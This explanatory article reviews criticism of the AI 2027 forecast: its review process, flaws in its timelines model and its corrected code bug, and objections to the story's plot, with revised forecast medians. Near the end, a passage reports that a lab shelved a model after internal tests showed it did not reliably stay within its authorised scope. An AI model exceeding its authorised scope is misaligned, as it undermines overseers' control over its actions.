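The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a set of AI scenarios in 2025. Its authors chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The authors discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

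CFG asked 20 experts from academia, civil society and government to challenge the draft scenarios, and excluded anyone directly affiliated with the AI industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and took part in structured feedback sessions that November. CFG asked them whether the scenarios were plausible and whether they left out important actors. It also asked specialists about their own fields. Biosecurity experts, for example, considered whether AI could help someone develop biological weapons. If reviewers are only invited to comment generally, a specialist passage like this may never be checked closely by anyone qualified.

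CFG also explains one substantial change that reviewers prompted. The early drafts assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, and the final version includes both outcomes as separate endings. Readers can't see who raised the objection or which other suggestions CFG turned down.

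The panel included people whose work it might have challenged. Kokotajlo and Lifland were on it, as were three of CFG's own senior fellows. Scenario writers who review one another may all miss an assumption they share. The process also missed some errors. For example, CFG's account of its method defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. The experts may never have seen that text, but a careful reader could have caught the contradiction.

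### Publishing every comment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, keeps a much fuller public record. Experts comment on a first draft, experts and governments comment on a second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary. People can register as expert reviewers by declaring relevant expertise. The authors respond to each comment in writing, and review editors check that the authors have properly considered the substantive ones. After finishing the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and responses. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments, about 51,000 of them on the second draft.

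Authors may still fail to fix a problem that reviewers raise. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage, and a 2010 inquiry by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, found that the authors had not adequately considered some of the comments. Investigators could establish this because the IPCC had kept the comments and replies. Outsiders cannot check AI 2027 in the same way.

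But a full comment round is slow. More than two years passed between the first expert review of the 2021 report and its publication, and an AI scenario would be badly out of date by then. Even CFG's eight months were long enough that it had to update one ending after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong models. CFG made its latest changes without another structured round of outside feedback.

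Scenario authors could copy just part of the procedure. A team with a hundred reviewers could publish the reviewers' objections with a short response to each. Some reviewers would probably be less frank in public, especially those who work for AI companies or governments, but the team could leave out their names.

### Should AI 2027 have gone to a journal?

The economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique excellent and argued that the AI 2027 team should have submitted their work to a journal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of the scenario's named reviewers, thought this was a strange lesson to draw. AI research moves quickly, and people in the field often don't wait for peer review.

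One reader replied that Mowshowitz had missed the point of journals. At a journal, an editor who is independent of the authors chooses anonymous referees, and the editor, not the authors, decides whether the revisions are good enough. The AI 2027 team made that decision about their own work. The reader also worried that people without the expertise to check the model see pages of serious-looking supplements, assume that the authors know what they are talking about, and probably never come across the critique. Journal review doesn't prevent open criticism either, since someone like titotal can still criticize a paper in detail after it comes out.

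The case for journal review is much stronger for the timelines model than for the story. A referee can check whether an equation behaves sensibly, but no one is an established expert on how a president would respond to superintelligence in 2027. Referees might still have missed what titotal found, because they are usually few and unpaid, and many don't run the code.

The delay might also have been shorter than critics of journals suggest. The journal *Futures* received the Intelligence Rising paper, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), in September 2024 and accepted it about five months later. Readers could use a preprint in the meantime. The AI 2027 team could similarly have released the story in April 2025, sent the model to a journal, and noted that referees had not yet checked it.

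### Printing the critics alongside

In an online discussion with Kokotajlo, a climate researcher worried that frightening scenarios could harm people's mental health and suggested a less formal kind of review. Experts, including critics of short timelines, would have to vouch for a scenario's rigour before its release. Alternatively, the authors could publish commentary by different experts alongside the scenario to show less informed readers the main disagreements.

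Kokotajlo replied that his first priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly. He doubted that approval from sceptics would make anyone feel better, and thought it could make matters worse because people would find the scenario harder to dismiss. He considered AI 2027 far more rigorous than other AI scenarios, but did not claim that it had gone through more review than climate scenarios. He liked the idea of printing sceptics' critiques alongside the text, and said his team might do some version of it in future.

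Printing critiques would take little extra time, since the authors would not have to satisfy the critics before publishing. Readers would also have learned far more about AI 2027 from critiques by Marcus and Ball than from hearing that both men liked it, because each could have named the step in the story where he stopped believing it.

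## What did critics find in the AI 2027 timelines model, and what was changed?

The timelines model that titotal criticised is a program of about 300 lines that estimates when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, and he did not critique the other supplements. In their first reply, the authors accepted several of his points but not the one that later mattered most, which they said they would probably never get to. Six months later, they reported a bug in that part of the code.

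### Two ways to estimate the date

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

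They then set how long the horizon must be before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the differences between METR's test tasks and real work, and for human testers who were not top experts. The simulation calculates when the horizon reaches the threshold, then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.

The authors preferred their other method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it and how much more progress AI would need to do the real job. Lifland's central estimates included 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 3 to handle large codebases, 6 to work without supplied tests and feedback, 6.9 to become fast and cheap enough, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. With two smaller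 gaps, these total 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Both methods then shorten the estimated time to account for AI helping with AI research.

### Why the horizon becomes infinite

Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Most of the remaining probability went to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Many curves are superexponential. In the one the authors chose, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so if the first takes D months, n doublings take

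D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D(1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As the number of doublings, n, grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. With D at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. Beyond that date the formula gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as lengths of time. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so it can't affect when the horizon becomes infinite.

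It does affect when AI reaches any particular finite horizon, but surprisingly little. This table gives the wait until AI can do tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours), before any other adjustment:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Superexponential growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 28 months | 42 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 36 months | 69 months |
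| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 45 months | 203 months |

An AI whose time horizon starts 60 times lower needs about six extra doublings. These add 27 months under exponential growth but only 8 under the superexponential curve, because by then each doubling takes well under two months. The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of the forecasters' disagreement about the threshold. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the horizon grows from Jurkovic's to Lifland's in under 8 months on that curve, compared with 28 months under exponential growth.

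titotal accepted that a formula which eventually breaks can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the model does stop using it at the threshold. But he wanted a reason to choose this curve over all the others.

### A sloth with an abacus

Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as mambo-12345, had spotted the problem within weeks of the launch. He reset the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and ran the full simulation. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026. He complained that the model would predict human-level AI within a few years however weak the starting system was.

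Lifland at first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 differed greatly. Johnson answered that the superexponential runs, 40–45% of the total, all finished early wherever they started, so they determined the early half of the distribution and the most likely year. Lifland then agreed that something was wrong. He would have thought steep superexponential growth much less likely if AI were that weak, but the code kept its probability the same.

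In their published reply, Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had built the trend quickly and roughly, and promised to make its influence clearer. They argued that the trend does not apply to capabilities as low as those of a sloth with an abacus, because neither the recent data nor the theoretical reasons for superexponential growth would hold at that level. They added that the benchmarks-and-gaps model was much less affected and that they had given it more weight in their own views.

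This is a fair defence against the sloth objection, since nobody was forecasting from that starting point. It is a weaker defence of the forecast that starts at 15 minutes. In the superexponential runs, the date depended almost entirely on two inputs, the 4.5 months and the 10%, and very little on what AI could do in 2025. AI 2027 gave a range for the 4.5 months but treated the 10% as exact.

### The case for ever-faster doublings

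The authors had several reasons to expect superexponential growth even without AI helping with research, and titotal went through them in turn.

The AI 2027 forecasters pointed to the recent drop in doubling time from 7 months to 3.5. titotal replied that, with so few data points, a switch to a faster but steady rate or a temporary burst would look the same. METR itself had warned that the speed-up might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. Johnson added that the forecasters were counting this evidence twice. They assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the faster doublings on its own, and then used the same doublings to support a second source of acceleration.

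The authors also argued that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and that this made the trend look more superexponential. titotal showed that it has the opposite effect. If the older models existed months before their release dates, progress from them to today's models took longer than the release dates suggest.

Their best argument is that someone who can work reliably for a month already has most of the skills needed to work for two, whereas a two-day task may need skills that a one-day task doesn't. Under the 10% rule, going from one month to two takes about 60% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubted that the argument holds for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. He suggested that an amateur can piece together a week's work from tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone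 with years of experience.

The authors noted that an AI better than humans at everything might have an infinite time horizon, though they doubted this would help much in predicting the next few years.

After the authors replied, titotal gave an example to support his point about long tasks. On the authors' central settings, the horizon grows from a thousand years of human work to ten thousand in about five weeks. Companies can't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the model counts AI's own contribution to research separately. He asked what would cause the improvement, and suspected that the authors were applying an intuition about people to AI. A person who takes on a much longer task can study and improve along the way, but an AI would need new training to do the same.

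### The error in the research speed-ups

The model represents AI's help with research as a multiplier. A value of 1.1 means research goes 10% faster than it would without AI. The multiplier rises as AI improves, so even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerate.

titotal ran this part of the model backwards. It put the speed of progress in 2022 at about 0.6 on the same scale, which made present-day progress 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from chatbots and coding assistants was 3–30%. The forecasters had entered a sensible value for the present, but the equation gave a senseless one for the past.

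According to the December 2025 correction to *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic meant to grow only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is AI's contribution, but their code grew the whole multiplier. If the multiplier is 1.1 today and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, it should be 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1), or about 1.87, at the halfway point. The code gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or about 3.06. When run backwards, the code also shrank the whole multiplier, which fell below 1 and made research appear slower than it would be without AI. The bug moved the model's median by about nine months.

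A reader in the online discussion had proposed much the same fix: separate human progress from AI progress and let only the AI part grow. But in their June reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they had not had a chance to examine this part of the critique closely, and that the overall speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. titotal had detected the problem with a test that did not depend on any view about the future of AI.

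### A graph that did not come from the model

A side note in AI 2027 explained the early-2027 date with a graph of METR's data and a steeply rising curve. Scott Alexander shared a version of the graph as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that a new AI model's result was consistent with the prediction but warned that it was far too early to call.

titotal could find no trace of the curve in the code. The caption claimed that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out the two earliest models, which made the curve fit better. After weeks of questions from titotal, Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it did not represent them.

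This matters more than a badly drawn illustration usually would, because people were judging new AI models against the curve. When a model appeared to match it, that looked like support for the forecast, even though the forecast had not produced the curve.

### The RE-Bench forecast

To estimate when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, the authors fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it came out at about 0.5, which would mean that AI had almost peaked. The authors had assumed a ceiling of about 2, and reported that moving it between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that all those values lie above the target score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the model would predict that AI never reaches the target.

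The authors' argument is stronger. Existing reference solutions score 1.0, so a ceiling of 0.5 is impossible, and the authors had reasons to think much higher scores were achievable.

titotal then found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% range of roughly early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges typed in by hand. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called the write-up's account a falsehood. He withdrew the word and apologised when he found the typed-in ranges in a table, but maintained that most readers would think the simulation used the fitted curve.

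Both forecasters also guessed that horizons would be doubling about every 3 months when AI reached the target, even for runs in which the doubling time was supposed to stay constant at 4.5 months. According to titotal, AI progress under Lifland's settings seemed to freeze for two years and then start again.

### Six curves through the same points

METR's chart had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched closely. One reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew six possible futures, without endorsing any of them:

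| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% faster | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster 2024–25 rate continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration that never reaches infinity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
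| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

Some of these fit only if a forecaster explains away certain points, for example by treating the earliest models as too weak to count. titotal complained that AI 2027 had done similar explaining away for one narrow set of futures and presented it as rigorous research.

Five of the six curves in the table reach the lower threshold by 2031. Another reader of the critique had made a simpler forecast from METR's data, with a median of 2030 and less than a 10% chance for 2027. titotal's critique therefore weakens the claim about 2027 much more than the claim that superhuman coders may arrive within a decade or so.

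### What Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted in June 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted three objections. They apologised for the graph and promised to fix it. They dropped the argument about release dates. They also agreed that the RE-Bench dates were inconsistent with the time-horizon projection, and thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model at all. It was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper. They also agreed to clarify that the "exponential" runs still sped up and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

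The AI 2027 team partly conceded that their superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary and that they should ideally have included uncertainty about its shape. But Lifland found titotal's gentler curve less plausible, if growth was superexponential at all. The team also agreed that more of the model should be tested against data, but said this wasn't yet feasible without leaving out important factors.

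They rejected the demand to keep intuition out of the parameters. Lifland strongly favoured adjusting a fitted curve when a forecaster knows something the data don't show. They also defended publishing what they considered the "least bad" timelines model, arguing that it exposed their reasoning to people like titotal and gave others something to improve on.

The authors originally replied that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later crossed this out and wrote that changes made because of titotal might well do so.

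One reader was unconvinced by "least bad", since being better than the alternatives doesn't make a forecast good enough to rely on. He argued that if the authors chose the function and then picked parameters that felt right, they might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Another reader defended the model as a sanity check, saying the authors already had a worldview and used the model to see whether that worldview broke sharply with existing trends. The first reader replied that titotal's six curves show how easily almost any worldview could pass such a check.

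Lifland agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned some of them towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. He also said that the modelling had changed those beliefs and was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028. This is some evidence that the model helped shape their views.

### Mowshowitz's defence

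In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through titotal's article point by point. He objected to its tone, especially the word "bad" in the title, and thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of a physics model. He argued that a rough probability with stated reasons is still useful, because people have to make decisions about AI anyway.

He conceded that Lifland and Jurkovic should have treated more of their inputs as uncertain, that the 15-nanosecond test showed something was wrong, and that the backwards run was technically correct. To fix the nanosecond problem, he suggested starting the superexponential effect only once the horizon is at least a few minutes long. He also worried more than titotal did that Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds for a superhuman coder were far apart in one method, while their thresholds for the equivalent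 step in the other were identical.

Mowshowitz sided with the authors on the curve itself. He thought it described a process that was only about to begin, so it didn't need to match the past. He saw little to stop an AI that can keep up an effort for a year from doing so for two, provided it can recover from its mistakes. He also accepted an infinite result, because he thought the model could acceptably produce nonsense once it reached the point where AI progress runs away.

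titotal's five-week example is a challenge to that view as well. Mowshowitz explains why very long tasks might not be much harder than long ones. He gives no reason why the improvement should arrive on the model's schedule, and the date depends on the schedule. A curve that describes a future change also can't get much support from past data, so Mowshowitz's defence leaves the 45% and the 10% resting mostly on judgement.

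Mowshowitz concluded that the criticisms challenged only "the price", meaning the dates and probabilities, and not the fundamental findings. But the model exists to estimate dates and probabilities. He himself guessed that progress would be slower than the authors thought.

### The year in the title

Other critics focused more on how the team had presented the date than on the equations. *Comments on AI 2027* called the name very odd, given that the forecasters' medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. It argued that, by the forecasters' own beliefs, the warning would probably look false just before people needed it. One of the scenario's authors replied that each forecaster's most likely year was roughly 2027, and that the 2033 median came from outside forecasters.

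A similar argument followed *My AI predictions for 2027*, which predicted much slower progress. Someone apparently from the AI 2027 team replied that they all agreed timelines were longer than 2027. The post's author feared that in 2028 people would dismiss concern about AI as they had dismissed the 2012 apocalypse. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and thought the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer or rewritten the story with a later date.

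The critic doubted that more disclaimers would have helped. AI 2027 already contained several, he said, but its statistics, citations and even typography made it look like solid academic work. Lifland had earlier hesitated to add a prominent warning to the timelines forecast because he feared some readers would then think it useless, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning. In the exchange with this critic, he drafted a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The same wording appeared at the top of the forecast in December 2025, a month after the team put its note about modes and medians on the scenario's front page.

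AI 2027 incorporated both objections, but late. Nearly a million people had visited the website in the first few weeks, and few of them are likely to have returned to check for new disclaimers.

### The revisions of May and December 2025

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before titotal published. Mowshowitz attributes the revision to a draft of titotal's critique, but Johnson probably deserves more credit. Lifland had told Johnson that he could make the 10% uncertain, and that ideally superexponential growth would have some chance of starting after each doubling instead of only at the start. The May version included both changes, and each method's median forecast was two years later than before.

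titotal welcomed the uncertainty but found the delayed start bizarre. The new version gave superexponential growth about a 90% chance of starting eventually. If it hasn't started yet, he argued, the recent speed-up can't be evidence for it. Lifland replied that the argument about long tasks is much stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten, so a delayed start makes sense.

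In December the team replaced both methods. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), horizons grow with "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so progress slows if companies run short of chips, money or researchers. Johnson had complained that the old trends left out such limits. The new model also starts directly from METR's trend, without using RE-Bench as an intermediate step.

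The team reports that its median for the full automation of coding moved 3–5 years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the announcement, put the shift at about 3 years. The team credits the shift mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says that the modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. titotal had criticised this part of the model, but the team set that criticism aside in June. It has since found much more wrong with this part than a nine-month bug, although it isn't clear how much of the rebuilding it did because of him.

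The AI 2027 team kept the superexponential curve. They now argue that AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, so the horizon should become infinite, though they warn that this depends on how one defines the horizon. In April they had mentioned this argument without fully endorsing it. Users who disagree can now choose exponential or slowing growth on the model's website. The team also states that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

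The new model does not address titotal's complaint about complexity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, compared with 8 in METR's own alternative. It also finds that changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the predicted date for automating coding from 2028 to 2049.

This sensitivity isn't necessarily a mistake. If the date does depend on whether long tasks get easier for AI, a good model should show that, and this one shows it more clearly than its predecessor. But the forecast still depends on the premise that Johnson and titotal attacked in 2025.

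### Medians that moved later, then earlier

In the table below, the April and May 2025 forecasts are for a superhuman coder, and those from December on are for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone.

| Forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| April 2025, time-horizon extension, Lifland's settings | 2027 |
| April 2025, benchmarks-and-gaps, Lifland's settings | 2028 |
| April 2025, Lifland's overall view | 2030 |
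| May 2025, revised time-horizon extension | 2029 |
| May 2025, revised benchmarks-and-gaps | 2030 |
| December 2025, new model, Lifland's settings | late 2030 |
| December 2025, Lifland's overall view | mid-2032 |
| April 2026, Lifland's overall view | mid-2030 |

An automated coder doesn't have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer, so it should arrive sooner than a superhuman coder. The table therefore understates how far Lifland's views moved in 2025. The old model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gives 2032.

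Lifland's overall forecasts were also later than his models' results. In April 2025 he added more than a year to allow for unknown mistakes, and the authors later found some. In December he added about a year and a half, mainly for mistakes he might have missed and possible shortages of training data.

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 at the launch to late 2029 in December. He wrote that he was mostly going with the new model over his intuition that the automated coder was less than five years away. By April 2026 his median had returned to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved earlier by about the same amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

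Criticism and new data seem to have moved the forecasts in opposite directions. In May 2025, the team pushed its forecast later after receiving feedback, and titotal ran the model backwards and exposed a fault that made a nine-month difference. The team attributes the larger shift in December mostly to better modelling. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast to 2028 before publication, so these critics did not influence it. Mowshowitz attributes that move to events since the launch, but Alexander had reported it on launch day.

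The team shortened its timelines in 2026, but these changes are harder to trace to any critic, since neither Johnson nor titotal had given a reason to expect AI sooner. The team now updates its forecasts regularly as new evidence and analyses come in. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published after AI 2040: Plan A, it reports that its timelines have become slightly shorter again and that it feels somewhat more confident because both its modelling and its evidence have improved.

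## Which objections to the AI 2027 story did its authors accept?

AI 2027 drew objections to its plot, and its authors accepted many of them, often within weeks of publication. They mostly replied in blog posts and comment threads and did not change the plot. A few of the objections appeared later in the authors' work. They now think the leading American companies are much closer together than in the story. In August 2026 they also added to their model of AI research a delay that resembles one of the earliest criticisms.

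### Can one slow task hold back everything else?

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives only about a year after AI can code better than any human. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, examined the estimates behind that timeline in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. AI 2027's authors estimated that, without AI help or extra computing power, people would need 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that outdoes the best human researcher, another 19 years to make one that is vastly better than any researcher, and another 95 to reach superintelligence.

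The authors then assumed that AI speeds up research 5-fold at the start of the first period, 25-fold at the start of the second and 250-fold at the start of the third. Dividing each period by its speed-up gives 0.68, 0.76 and 0.38 years, or 1.8 years in total. Their model's total is lower because the speed-up keeps rising within each period.

Newman objected on the basis of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about programs in which only some parts can run faster. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest stays at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

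1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if s is infinite, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p). A 250-fold speed-up therefore fails if more than 1/250 of the work, or 0.4%, stays at the old speed. This table applies the same limit to each of AI 2027's milestones:

| Milestone | Assumed speed-up | Most work that can stay at the old speed | Equivalent in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 8 hours |
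| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 96 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 72 seconds |

Newman doubted that AI could speed up nearly all the work AI companies do. That work includes collecting and cleaning data, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

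Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply that Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed. He pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as the best humans at everything the job requires, so AI has not reached that milestone if one essential task still needs a person. Even at a task where the AI is only as good as a person, it can work 30 times as fast. To illustrate, Greenblatt imagined a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster. He expected that mathematics would then progress more than 1,000 times as fast, however many different tasks it involves.

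Newman largely accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone, but said he might now expect the milestones to take longer, because a task that is hard to automate would delay the superhuman researcher's arrival instead of slowing research afterwards. One of AI 2027's authors stood by the team's treatment of bottlenecks, but thought it reasonable to suspect that the forecast was optimistic in the way project plans usually are. Lifland admitted that the team had never got around to properly justifying the last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence.

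But AI researchers, unlike Greenblatt's mathematicians, need computers. However fast an AI thinks, it has to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Suppose experiments take up half of all research time. Even if everything else became instantaneous, a 250-fold speed-up would require the AI to learn as much from one experiment as people learn from 125.

Greenblatt thought something like this was possible. He guessed that the typical employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using computing power than the best one. If an AI surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps, it would be 100 times better than that employee. He considered this a reasonable extrapolation, but nobody has observed research skill nearly that far above the human range. He also thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high.

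Later evidence gives Newman's worry some support. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. The project says this implies a much smaller speed-up for AI research as a whole, because computing power is limited.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admitted that until recently the authors' model had left out the time needed to retrain an AI with each improved algorithm. Including this time made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, and the update warned that the authors might have missed similar delays. It doesn't credit Newman, but he had listed managing training runs among the activities the authors' forecast neglected.

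### How far ahead is the leading company?

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees with AI 2027 that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI but giving his personal views, he mostly praises the story but calls its treatment of competition "very wrong". AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals 3–9 months behind it. Harms thinks the leading companies are closer than that and will stay close, because researchers change employers, talk at parties, publish their results and sometimes spy.

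Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that even a small lead would turn into a large gap in ability once AI sped up research. If research runs at 25 times its normal speed, a two-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress. In a comment to Harms, Kokotajlo conceded that the race had looked closer to him over the previous six months. He still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would be a couple of months ahead within a few years.

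AI Futures Project put the actual lead at 0–2 months in its grading. One reader objected that even this estimate was too simple, because different companies now lead in different areas.

A closer race does little to weaken the race ending, since a company with rivals right behind it has more reason to hurry. But it makes the slowdown ending harder to believe, because a committee that pauses one company's work doesn't stop the others. Harms thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work.

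### Would companies keep their best models secret?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its best models internally for months before the public sees anything comparable. Harms expected companies to release such models because they need to impress investors and potential employees. He also doubted that people at AI companies could keep quiet about a success.

The evidence at the start of 2026 favoured Harms. One reader of the grading estimated that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after company staff did.

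By autumn the evidence was more mixed. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying users were due to get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests over the following days. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

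OpenAI has therefore begun to hold back some of its strongest capabilities, as OpenBrain does, but a delay of days for Astra is much shorter than the story's months of secrecy. The authors also meant secrecy to let one company race ahead unnoticed, and a company that withholds a misbehaving model because of its behavior may not gain that advantage.

### How would Washington and Beijing respond?

Harms thought the American government in the story was too sane. He found President Trump wildly unpredictable and doubted that Trump would defer to his advisers as the story describes. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that the administration's policies varied wildly in quality, but cited its recent decision to stop China buying Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that it sometimes took good advice on AI. Within months, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s to China again. The reversal fits Harms's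 description better than theirs, though one decision about chips is weak evidence of how a president would handle a superintelligence.

Two critics disagreed with the story's treatment of China. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the authors underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. Harms also expected stronger Chinese competition, but he focused on the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. He thought governments usually change their minds gradually, and that China would be fairly content to follow closely behind.

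Harms was right about the chapter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it more of a miss, since its authors would probably have heard if China had consolidated its AI projects. They stand by the story's six-month gap between the United States and China. One index of AI ability suggests about four months, but they suspect it understates the gap. They also say they aren't China experts. Philip's prediction could still come true, but China had not overtaken the United States by the time of the update.

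Harms had also predicted worse security at AI companies. By mid-2026 in the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The update's authors doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

### Does progress slow down as AI spreads?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that AI progress would limit itself. In his view, start-ups that sell AI turn into slower corporate suppliers, computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research, and people push back more as AI affects their lives more.

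Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that these effects were real and important, but replied that most of the progress in their story happens out of public view, before AI has spread much further through society. Leicht had anticipated this reply. He argued that companies need ever larger investments to keep going, and that investors will want to see successful products.

The authors answered that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year. They argued that private demonstrations should keep investors funding companies for that long, since the company Safe Superintelligence had reached a $30 billion valuation without making a product. But this reply only covers the final year. Before that, Leicht's three effects can all slow companies down.

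So far, the money has come from products. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion AI 2027 projected. This supports Leicht's view that deployment pays for progress, but it also means companies have been able to afford more research as AI has spread.

The grading contains a hint of his second effect. Its authors' best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run in the year after GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. But they were extremely unsure, and companies might have had other reasons for not doing one, such as getting better results from other kinds of training.

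Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, raised a simpler economic objection. He calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The authors didn't dispute the figure but rejected the conclusion, because the computing power behind the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 17% in about six weeks. They agreed that a full recession might matter more.

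### How worried would the public be?

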